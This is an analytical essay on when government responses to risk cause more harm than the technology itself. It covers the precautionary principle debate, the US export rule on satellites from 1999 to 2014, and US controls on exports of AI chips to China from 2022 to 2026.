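# When government responses to AI risk do more harm than the technology

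## How a policy can do more harm than the danger it answers

Governments respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with licences, bans, import taxes and export limits, which they have long applied to other technologies. These measures can prevent harm, but they can also cause it, sometimes more than the technology would have. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. The same caution delayed propranolol, a heart drug that British doctors could already prescribe and that might have saved American patients, though no one can identify which ones.

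### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator usually has to decide about a new product before anyone knows how dangerous it is. It can raise a false alarm by restricting something that would have done little harm, or miss a danger by leaving a real hazard unrestricted, so that people suffer. The statistical labels "type I error" and "type II error" are little help here because they are used inconsistently. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2015) uses "type II" for the approval of an unsafe drug, while *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* calls the same mistake type 1.

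Officials have good reason to fear missing a danger more than blocking something useful. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and often have lawyers. When a patient dies for want of an unapproved drug, neither the patient nor the family knows that it would have worked. The harm from a drug on the market can be observed, but there is no record of what a good drug would have done if it never reached the market. In the early 1980s, Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials and asked why they would not act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

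Viscusi later put a similar choice to 91 American state judges, asking them to imagine they ran a drug company with two versions of a contrast agent for medical scans. The old version was firmly established to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, though some scientists put the risk at zero and others at one in 50,000. Fifty-seven percent of the judges chose the old drug, mostly because they thought a known risk exposed the company to less liability.

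Viscusi and Zeckhauser express this bias as a weight, *w*, on the deaths that a treatment causes. A patient should take a treatment that raises the chance of survival by *i* and lowers it by *r* when *i* is greater than *w* × *r*. Someone who counts deaths from the treatment and deaths from the disease equally has a *w* of 1. At a *w* of 1.5, a treatment that kills 10 percent of patients must save more than 15 percent. Zeckhauser's wife faced this choice over a bone marrow transplant, which her doctors did not like to perform. They put the risk of dying from the treatment at 4 percent and guessed the gain in survival at 10 percent, so only a *w* above 2.5 could have justified refusing. She had the transplant and recovered.

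The bias weakens when the people a delay hurts can organise. AIDS activists protested against the FDA in October 1988, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs.

### The sum for judging a policy

Whether a policy did more good than harm is a matter of subtraction:

net effect = harm prevented − direct cost − displaced harm − lasting effects

A policy's direct harm is what people lose immediately, including the benefits of anything they can no longer have. Displaced harm comes from what they use or do instead. Lasting effects continue after the policy ends, as when other countries retaliate or a laboratory moves abroad and does not come back. Each is measured against what would have happened without the policy.

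Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country bans a new weedkiller. Over ten years the weedkiller would have done harm worth $1,000 million, counting illness and death in money. The ban prevents 90 percent of that, since some farmers smuggle. Lost harvests and enforcement cost $200 million. Farmers go back to an older weedkiller, which does $250 million more harm than it would otherwise have done. A trading partner retaliates and a chemical firm closes its research centre, for another $150 million. The costs come to $600 million, and the ban is worth having by $300 million. Now keep everything the same and change only the guess about how dangerous the weedkiller was:

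| Harm without the ban ($ million) | Harm prevented | Total costs | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 600 | +2,100 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 600 | +300 |
| 667 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 | 450 | 600 | −150 |
| 100 | 90 | 600 | −510 |

Two people can therefore agree on every cost of a ban and still disagree about whether to impose it. Hindsight does not always settle the matter either. Suppose officials saw a 20 percent chance of the $3,000 million danger and an 80 percent chance of the $100 million one. The ban would gain $12 million on average, so it would narrowly be the right decision. Yet there would be an 80 percent chance of it turning out to be a false alarm that cost the country $510 million. If the chance of the large danger were only 15 percent, the ban would lose nearly $120 million on average.

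Whether a ban does more harm than good can also depend on what would have happened without it. The manufacturer might have printed warnings and the farmers might have bought gloves, which would have cut the harm from $1,000 million to $600 million. The ban then prevents only $540 million of harm, for a net loss of $60 million. People often make the mistake of comparing a policy with a world in which nobody does anything about the danger.

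The harm a policy causes should also be measured against what would have happened without it. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of labourers who die while cleaning up toxic waste sites. Because they would have run some risk in other jobs, only the deaths beyond those expected in that other work count against the clean-up law.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, so economists have to estimate it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose that one province bans the weedkiller and its neighbour does not. Poisonings fall from 100 a year to 70 in the first province and from 90 to 80 in the second. Since poisonings fell by 10 in the neighbouring province without a ban, the better estimate of the ban's effect is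 20 fewer poisonings, not 30. The method assumes that poisonings would have changed by the same amount in both provinces without the ban, and a careful study checks whether they did so in earlier years. It fails if something else affects poisonings in only one province at the same time, or if the ban affects the neighbour too, as when the banned weedkiller ends up on the neighbour's fields. When a policy covers a whole country at once, there may be no neighbour to compare.

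### How the technology gets the blame

An accident or alarm usually sets off public fear and a government order at about the same time. The illnesses and bankruptcies of the next few years then all date from the same week, so timing alone doesn't show whether the technology, the fear or the order caused them. Few people remember the order, though they remember the accident by name.

Records that classify harm by its physical cause also hide the policy's role. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2003) reports a worry of Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. Whitman said that in parts of the West and Midwest, the cost of removing natural arsenic had forced water companies to close, and their customers had dug wells with even worse water. A doctor who treats one of those customers will correctly record arsenic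 poisoning, but the record will not mention the water rule.

Sunstein uses the term "system neglect" for people's habit of attending to one problem and overlooking the effects of the remedy. After the reactor accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union evacuated and resettled 400,000 people. Sunstein quotes the French cancer specialist Maurice Tubiana, who thought that the authorities should have weighed the anxiety, depression and suicides that came with the move against the harm it may have prevented. Anyone who does count those suicides is likely to attribute them to the accident rather than to the resettlement.

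People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a policy for harm the technology caused. A company with a bad product, for example, may readily blame its losses on the regulator. Testing either claim requires evidence from people who were exposed to the technology or the policy, but not both.

### Risk against risk

Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) collects cases of risk-risk tradeoffs, in which efforts to reduce one risk raised another. The target risk is the one a measure aims to reduce. A countervailing risk is one the measure itself creates, either by displacing harm or by causing it directly. Car airbags are a clear example because American officials had counted both the lives saved and the deaths caused by 1997. According to the figures Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags, which children sat behind, had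 saved 164 people and killed 32. Both were worth having, but one death for every five lives saved is a poor rate for a safety device. Engineers could weaken the airbags, which would save some children but lead to more adult deaths, or they could design an airbag that protected both groups better. Wiener mainly argues for seeking options of the second kind before accepting a tradeoff.

Wiener borrows the idea from medicine, where researchers measure the harm that treatment causes, known as iatrogenic harm. A Harvard team reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State and found that care had injured 3.7 percent of patients, and that 14 percent of those injuries were fatal. Regulation has no such count. Wiener blames the harm regulation does on agencies that each look after one risk and interest groups that draw attention to some dangers and ignore others. He still thought it "almost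 sure" that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than it hurt, but conceded that this is hard to test because it means comparing what happened with a different history of regulation.

The main objection to this school is that it counts the unintended harms of regulation but not the unintended benefits. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), point out that limits on carbon monoxide from cars, meant to clean the air, also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Leaving out such benefits biases the analysis against regulation, so the harm prevented in the sum above has to include harm that nobody was trying to prevent.

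### The precautionary principle

Much of this argument has been about the precautionary principle, or, in everyday language, "better safe than sorry". In its weak form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to that. The strong form also requires the maker of a risky product to prove that it is acceptable. The best-known version of the strong form came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin.

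In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) calls the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralysing. Sunstein's earlier article gives the full reasoning. Under the strong form of the principle, a possible risk to health or the environment is enough to require regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But there are possible risks whether or not a government regulates. The principle forbids nuclear power because it might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids a ban on nuclear power, because a ban means more coal, which also kills. A principle that forbids every option gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people find it useful only because they see some of the risks and not others. They feel losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than machines, and fear whatever comes easily to mind.

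Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked a caricature. On Sachs's definition, the principle applies only to serious threats and creates a presumption that the maker can overcome. Legislators decide what the maker must show, and may choose a cost-benefit test. American law has worked this way for decades, for new drugs and pesticides among other things, without paralysing the country. Sachs also cites Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who found that many supposed risk-risk tradeoffs were hypothetical or never came about.

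Sachs is right that a presumption can be coherent. But whoever carries the burden of proof loses when the evidence is missing, and the delay harms the public as well as the maker. Drug approval, which Sachs offers as proof that strong precaution works, is also the critics' standard example of the harm it does. Sunstein's replacement, a principle reserved for catastrophes, applies only where the cost of prevention is not huge. Sachs objects that preventing a catastrophe nearly always costs a great deal. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, Mandel and Gathii (2006) likewise accept much of Sunstein's criticism but find his replacement deficient.

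A subtler argument against waiting is that people learn about a technology by using it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a patient who must choose a treatment twice. One treatment is known to work half the time, so using it for both rounds yields one healthy period on average. The other is untested, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which also averages half. The patient should try the untested one first. If it works, the estimate of its success rate rises to two thirds and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the patient switches to the known treatment. This yields about 1.08 healthy periods on average, more than the known treatment alone, because the success rate is uncertain and the patient can change course after seeing the first result.

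The argument depends on that last condition. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight AI model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to run.

### Who thinks that AI rules are the larger danger

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which companies may release new technology without asking and governments deal with harm afterwards. Thierer (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Congress must keep out "European-style regulation", and R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* also argues for one federal policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. *Counterpoint*, an essay in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, supports the same view with a model from the Mercatus Center, where Thierer used to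 work. In the model, a 5 percent regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 more deaths and a 25 percent delay leads to 112,400. These totals are a fair illustration of direct harm, but they depend on how safe the cars prove to be and on whether regulation, rather than engineering, determines how quickly they are introduced.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contends that every historical technology carried risks and that the benefits dwarfed them. That claim is too broad. Sunstein, himself a critic of precaution, points to studies of asbestos and other hazards on which governments moved too slowly. Cato also argues that rules are futile when anyone can download a capable model for free. This is a difficulty for regulators, but also for permissionless innovation, which relies on fixing problems after they occur.

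*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), by Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, describes a "tech panic cycle" of four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. They recount that Victorian newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and that in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. From this history they conclude that lawmakers should pause new rules aimed at generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, until the panic passes. But their cases are printed books, recorded sound and film, whose critics mostly feared for morals and musicians' jobs. A list of fears that faded cannot show how often fears fade, and a broader count of past alarms, including those that proved true, is less reassuring.

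Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* agrees that old fears of the printing press and the railway were overwrought, but argues that governments still had to regulate railway rates and worker safety, and did well to regulate the technology's effects instead of the technology itself. The 2019 essay also played down the larger fears about AI on the ground that research towards human-like AI was progressing slowly, which is no longer true. The law professor Neil Richards, answering Thierer's side at the same House hearing, argued that overriding state AI laws would remove the protections that make people trust AI enough to use it. If he is right, some regulation lets more people benefit from AI.

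People on different sides of this debate have interests in its outcome. AI companies gain from light rules. R Street and Cato favour light rules for most industries, so their view of AI was predictable. Cato warns, however, that large companies may welcome heavy rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, though a threshold that only the biggest models cross would spare small firms. Grady and Castro accuse alarmists of exaggerating to raise money, and their examples include monks and musicians defending their livelihoods. Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops. Brookings discloses at the end of its essay that it takes money from Microsoft and AT&T.

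## American export rules for satellites, 1999 to 2014

In 1998 Congress voted to put commercial satellites on the same export list as tanks and missiles, and they stayed there from March 1999 until November 2014. Congress wanted to stop American companies from helping China improve its missiles. Critics say the rule barely slowed China and drove customers to European manufacturers, and opponents of limits on AI chips cite it as a warning.

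### Three failed launches

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, each project needed a presidential waiver. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, last updated in 2003.

Chinese rockets exploded in 1992, January 1995 and February 1996, each time destroying an American-built satellite. After the third explosion, insurers wanted outsiders to check the Chinese account of the crash. Loral, which had built the lost satellite, chaired a committee of engineers from several Western firms, including its rival Hughes. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing and gave them a report before consulting the State Department. Loral maintained that the Chinese had already traced the crash to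 a faulty solder joint and that the committee merely agreed.

Hughes had investigated the 1995 crash in much the same way. One licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared its report for release without asking the State or Defense Department. Defense officials later concluded that Hughes had shown the Chinese serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on a rocket's nose cone.

In 1996 Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules were looser. In April 1998 the New York Times reported that prosecutors were investigating Loral and Hughes. The House of Representatives then set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, which produced *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), known as the Cox Report. The report recorded the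 Defense Department's view that Loral's committee had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause of the 1996 crash.

Congress passed the satellite law in the autumn of 1998, before Cox's committee approved its report on 30 December, although many accounts describe the law as a response to the Cox Report. The law also dealt with conduct that was already illegal, because helping to fix a foreign rocket required a State Department licence even when Commerce licensed the satellite. Loral later settled with the State Department for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million.

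### What needed a licence

The State Department controls military exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. From 1999 these covered commercial satellites, every part modified for use in one, and the technical knowledge behind them. A company needed an agreement with the State Department before its engineers could discuss a design with a foreign customer. For launches outside NATO and a few other allied countries, it also had to pay for Defense Department monitors to oversee the technical exchanges.

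The fullest account of how the rules worked is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), for which the Commerce Department surveyed 274 space businesses and received 202 replies. The average wait for a technical agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Larger sales also had to go to Congress, which companies said added two to nine months. Some foreign customers would not sign a contract until Congress had cleared the sale, but the government would not send a sale to Congress without a signed contract.

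The delays were partly due to staffing. According to government auditors' figures in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009), the median wait for an arms export licence of any kind rose from 13 days in 2002 to 26 in 2006, by which time more than 10,000 applications were waiting.

The government turned down only about 1 percent of the surveyed companies' applications. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent of them without conditions and denied or returned 0.3 percent, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

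Resale rules gave foreign manufacturers another reason to avoid American parts. If a French company put one American component into a satellite, however little the component was worth, it needed Washington's permission to sell the satellite to another country. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a foreign manufacturer could usually resell without permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of the value. The two departments found that no other country controlled the resale of foreign satellites this way, and that the uncertainty had led foreign companies to avoid American suppliers. One American company told the Commerce Department that it was "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

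### European satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained nothing the American rules covered. Their main attraction was that customers could launch them from China. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Chinese rocket in 2010, at a price that may have been up to 40 percent below Western bids. European governments encouraged the trend. The European Space Agency paid for substitutes for American components, and the makers of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, redesigned it with French parts.

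The "ITAR-free" label was not always accurate. The State Department investigated the best-selling ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, and found that it had contained American parts all along, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Several American suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free satellites.

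### The estimates of lost business

Companies in the 2007 survey estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. The annual loss was about 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue but, by Hoffner's figures, 17 percent of its foreign sales. Paperwork and staff cost another $49 million a year. This came to about 1 percent of foreign sales for the largest companies and almost 8 percent for the smallest suppliers.

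The Commerce Department asked about lost sales again for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). This time 995 exporters chose from ranges of lost sales, and officials added up the low ends and the high ends separately. The total for 2009 to 2012 was between $988 million and $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. This annual figure is lower than the first survey's, even though the second survey reached many more organisations and covered all space export rules.

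The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated the losses from the rules at $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009 and about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. The revenue estimate is around $2 billion a year, more than three times what companies told the government. In the 2007 survey, no company reported laying anyone off because of export rules, and space employment grew by 22 percent between 2003 and 2006. Some companies may have hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and the survey did not cover the first four years of the rule, but 9,000 jobs a year still looks too high.

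All these figures depend on the industry's own estimates of what it would have sold without the rule, which it disliked. The figures also overstate the loss to the country, because engineers who do not build a satellite for a foreign customer can usually build something else.

Market share does not depend on companies' memories, but it changes with the measure. The Air Force Research Laboratory used three:

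| American share (percent) | Before the rule | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | 63 (1996–98) | 52 | 42 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84 (1994–98) | 79 | 65 |
| The same, high orbit only | 72 (1994–98) | 66 | 62 |

The high orbit is the one in which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The United States' share fell by 21, 19 or 10 percentage points, depending on the row. Other sources give larger falls. The Space Review, an online magazine, reports a drop from 83 to 50 percent, but adds that export rules were not the only cause. Breaking Defense cites a CSIS figure for "space commerce" that falls from about 70 percent to under 30.

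### The telecoms bust

The rule took effect just before the telecommunications industry collapsed. Iridium and Globalstar, American companies that had each launched dozens of low-orbit satellites for mobile phones, went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its network. American manufacturers had built most of these satellites, which is why the American share was so high in the late 1990s. The share would have fallen when the orders ran out, whatever Congress did. If low-orbit satellites are excluded, the drop in the number launched is about half as large.

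The bust can't explain all of the American decline. World revenue from building satellites was about the same in 1996 to 1998 and 2002 to 2006, at a little over $10 billion a year, but American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion as customers bought more satellites elsewhere. European governments were also investing directly in commercial satellites. European companies brought out three new basic models between 2002 and 2006, while American companies brought out none.

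Timing is a bigger problem for the critics. Hoffner points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often at least three years after the order. Customers therefore ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule took effect. Yet by 2001 the American share of revenue had already dropped from 63 to 52 percent, more than half of the total fall. The rule may have delayed some deliveries, but it can hardly have prevented orders that customers had already placed. The years before the rule are also a poor baseline, because many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still licensed most of them.

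The American share also recovered while the rule was still in force. It was returning to its old level by 2009, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, higher than before the rule. This measure includes government satellites, so American military orders may account for some of the recovery, and the share might have been even higher without the rule. Still, the recovery is a reason to doubt that the rule caused the whole fall.

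European manufacturers cannot serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study, because they gained the customers that American companies lost, and each of those sales would count twice, as an American loss and as a European gain. American rockets offer a rougher check. Their share of the international commercial market fell from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–2006. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the fall mainly to price and the end of the low-flying satellite networks, so American space companies were also losing ground for reasons other than the export rules.

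Given the surveys and the re-export rule, the United States almost certainly lost some sales. A few hundred million dollars a year is a reasonable estimate, though most of the fall in market share probably had other causes.

### The security case

The strongest argument for the rule starts with how similar satellite rockets are to nuclear missiles. China's Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets used the same booster as its DF-5A intercontinental missile. The Central Intelligence Agency compared 11 kinds of technology in satellite rockets and missiles and found that six were the same, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles. After the American reviews, China reported 28 successful launches in a row.

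The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* includes the findings of an interagency team, which worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure. That knowledge could make every Chinese missile more reliable, and nobody could take it back. The government could not rely on companies to guard it, because manufacturers, customers and insurers all wanted the next rocket to work. Three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 had no Defense Department monitors. An Air Force officer who monitored other launches told Congress that Hughes employees were often careless about what they discussed.

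Launch fees also went to the organisations that built China's missiles. Washington could stop European customers from using Chinese rockets as well by controlling the American parts in foreign satellites, and China launched no commercial satellites from 2001 until at least late 2003. If the rule made a successful nuclear attack on an American city even slightly less likely, it was worth a few hundred million dollars a year.

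How much the Chinese gained is disputed. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any help had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". A Defense Department assessment that year concluded that Hughes had probably not altered the strategic balance. Chinese engineers might have fixed their rockets without help, so the run of successful launches doesn't settle the question.

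There is also no good evidence that the rule slowed China afterwards. China launched the first test satellite of its own navigation system in 2000. Chinese operators bought European satellites instead of American ones, and China made 15 commercial launches between 2002 and early 2009. Young (2009), a retired Lockheed Martin executive, told Congress that a CSIS working group had found that export controls had not prevented the rise of foreign space programmes and had sometimes encouraged it. Several of the group's members came from the industry. Hoffner replies that Europe and China had their own reasons to build satellites, and that more research is needed on how much the rule slowed China.

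American satellite makers would have lost much of this Chinese business even without the 1999 rule. In September 2001 the State Department imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and it interpreted them as barring satellite exports to China's space industry. It imposed new sanctions in 2003 with the same effect.

The Defense Department had been among the most alarmed in the 1990s, but in 2012 it and the State Department told Congress that controlling widely available satellites under the rules for weapons gave "no noticeable benefit to national security". Foreign manufacturers could supply equivalents, and when they stopped buying American parts, Washington learned less about what other countries were building. The departments had an interest in this conclusion, since they wanted Congress to give the president back the power to decide how satellites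 were controlled. They did not ask for free trade with China, and they wanted to keep strict control of advice on launches and failures, which they considered the most dangerous thing an American company could pass on.

### The reform of 2014

In a defence act for 2013, Congress gave the president the power to return satellites to Commerce Department control. The new rules came out on 13 May 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and moved most commercial satellites and their parts back that November. Sales to close allies became much easier. The ban on China stayed, and it covers any American satellite part, even a single connector inside a European satellite. The change therefore did not help buyers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites so they could launch from China. In 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for some imaging satellites and spacecraft parts going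 to close allies, SpaceNews reported.

The 2014 rules are also the best guide to what Congress could have done in 1998. By then the Defense Department had begun to require monitors for launches of satellites that Commerce licensed. Congress could have kept that requirement, barred launches from China and punished companies that helped to repair Chinese rockets, without requiring a French manufacturer to ask permission to resell a satellite with an American part. Compared with that alternative, the 1999 rule reduced American suppliers' sales, delayed American allies and probably added little protection.

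## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. The policy differs from the satellite rule of 1999 because European companies could build a satellite nearly as good as an American one, whereas no company beyond Washington's reach can yet build an AI chip as good as those of Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market.

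AI chips provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips. The compute required has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. American officials wanted to deny this compute to China's armed forces and leading AI laboratories. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead, because China matches or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

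The United States restricts China's access to both AI chips and the means of making them. American companies may not freely sell China chips that exceed limits on processing speed and on memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves on and off the chip. Chinese companies also cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or have their AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia uses. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The limits on finished chips leave Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, but the limits on machines and memory keep it from making enough chips for them.

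### Four years of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues and enforces the controls. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of any AI chip as powerful as the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for its Chinese customers, and a year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the ban to those versions. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits.

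In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended chip licensing to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration never enforced it and announced in May that it would rescind it.

Trump officials changed their minds about Nvidia's H20 chip. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a model so good that American stocks fell, and in April the Commerce Department required a licence for H20 sales, which in effect stopped them. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. On 8 December it announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing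 power. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

China refused the chips that same month. In July 2026 the bureau's head told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China began to admit them only in August, in limited numbers for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

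American policy tightened again in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted some of its chips to China, and the company says it obeys all export laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released days later on 16 November and in effect from the 19th, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Existing centres have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless they are for an American company. The rule formally ended the January 2025 rule, which had not been enforced. Nvidia said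 on 17 November that it had stopped selling the H200 in China.

Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive after 11 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions, but Congress may disagree. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), lawmakers have bills on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and on tracking rules.

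### The argument that the controls backfire

Critics of the controls argue that American companies lose their Chinese customers and so have less to spend on research. The customers go to Huawei, which no longer has to compete with Nvidia and can invest the proceeds in better chips. Eventually, on this view, China no longer needs American chips and sells its own to the rest of the world. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the argument briefly, and Balbontin's *Backfire* (2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes it at more length, drawing on earlier controls against Huawei.

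Huang has made much the same case for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from the sales he was defending, so his account of the market needs checking against figures from other sources.

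#### Lost sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95 percent to zero. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Huang's figure excludes chips that reached China illegally, and the decline is partly due to Beijing, which discouraged or refused chips that Washington was prepared to let Nvidia sell.

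Nvidia also had other buyers. McGuire notes that it could barely keep up with American demand, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia's sales will rise from 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. When TSMC's production capacity is limited, Nvidia can usually sell to American buyers the chips it cannot sell in China. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China alone, and the sudden ban in April 2025 led the company to take a charge of more than $5 billion.

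Balbontin estimates that restrictions on selling to Huawei cost American companies, including Intel, Qualcomm and Teradyne, at least $33 billion in sales from 2021 to 2024. The estimate covers the restrictions of 2019 and 2020, with which the first Trump administration tried to cripple Huawei as a maker of phones and network equipment, not the later AI chip rules.

The best evidence of damage to American suppliers comes from a 2024 staff study at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and three colleagues. They examined American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell afterwards. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not under controls,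 and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost trade at home or in friendly countries. Unlike Nvidia, most of these suppliers did not have other buyers waiting, so the study is a better guide to how controls affect an ordinary parts maker than to how they affect Nvidia.

#### Money for research

The argument that losing Chinese sales reduces research spending does not hold for Nvidia. Its annual reports show that research and development spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, a period in which the first two rounds of controls took effect. It has kept releasing new generations of chips, and McGuire expects its best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in late 2025. Nvidia might have spent even more with Chinese revenue, but a company worth more than $4 trillion had ample money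 for research.

Smaller American suppliers may well have cut research when their profits fell. This makes Balbontin's broader warning that controls can weaken American companies while Chinese ones keep investing more plausible for these suppliers. He also reports that Huawei's research budget grew faster in percentage terms than any other large technology company's.

#### A protected market for Huawei

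Huawei has gained customers. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the controls, reports in *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million over the same period. According to Balbontin, the H20 ban increased sales of Huawei's rival chip almost immediately.

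It is harder to say how much of this growth would have happened anyway. Balbontin himself reports that Huawei anticipated American restrictions as early as 2012 and had more than six years to prepare, with heavy support from the Chinese government. Beijing also protected Huawei by keeping American chips out, and it seems willing to bear some shortage of compute to give its own chipmakers a market. When Washington offered the H200, a far better chip than the H20 that China had already refused, China refused it in January and then let in only small numbers. A government that wanted as much compute as possible would have taken them. McGuire's view in December 2025, that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win permission to buy something better, now looks doubtful.

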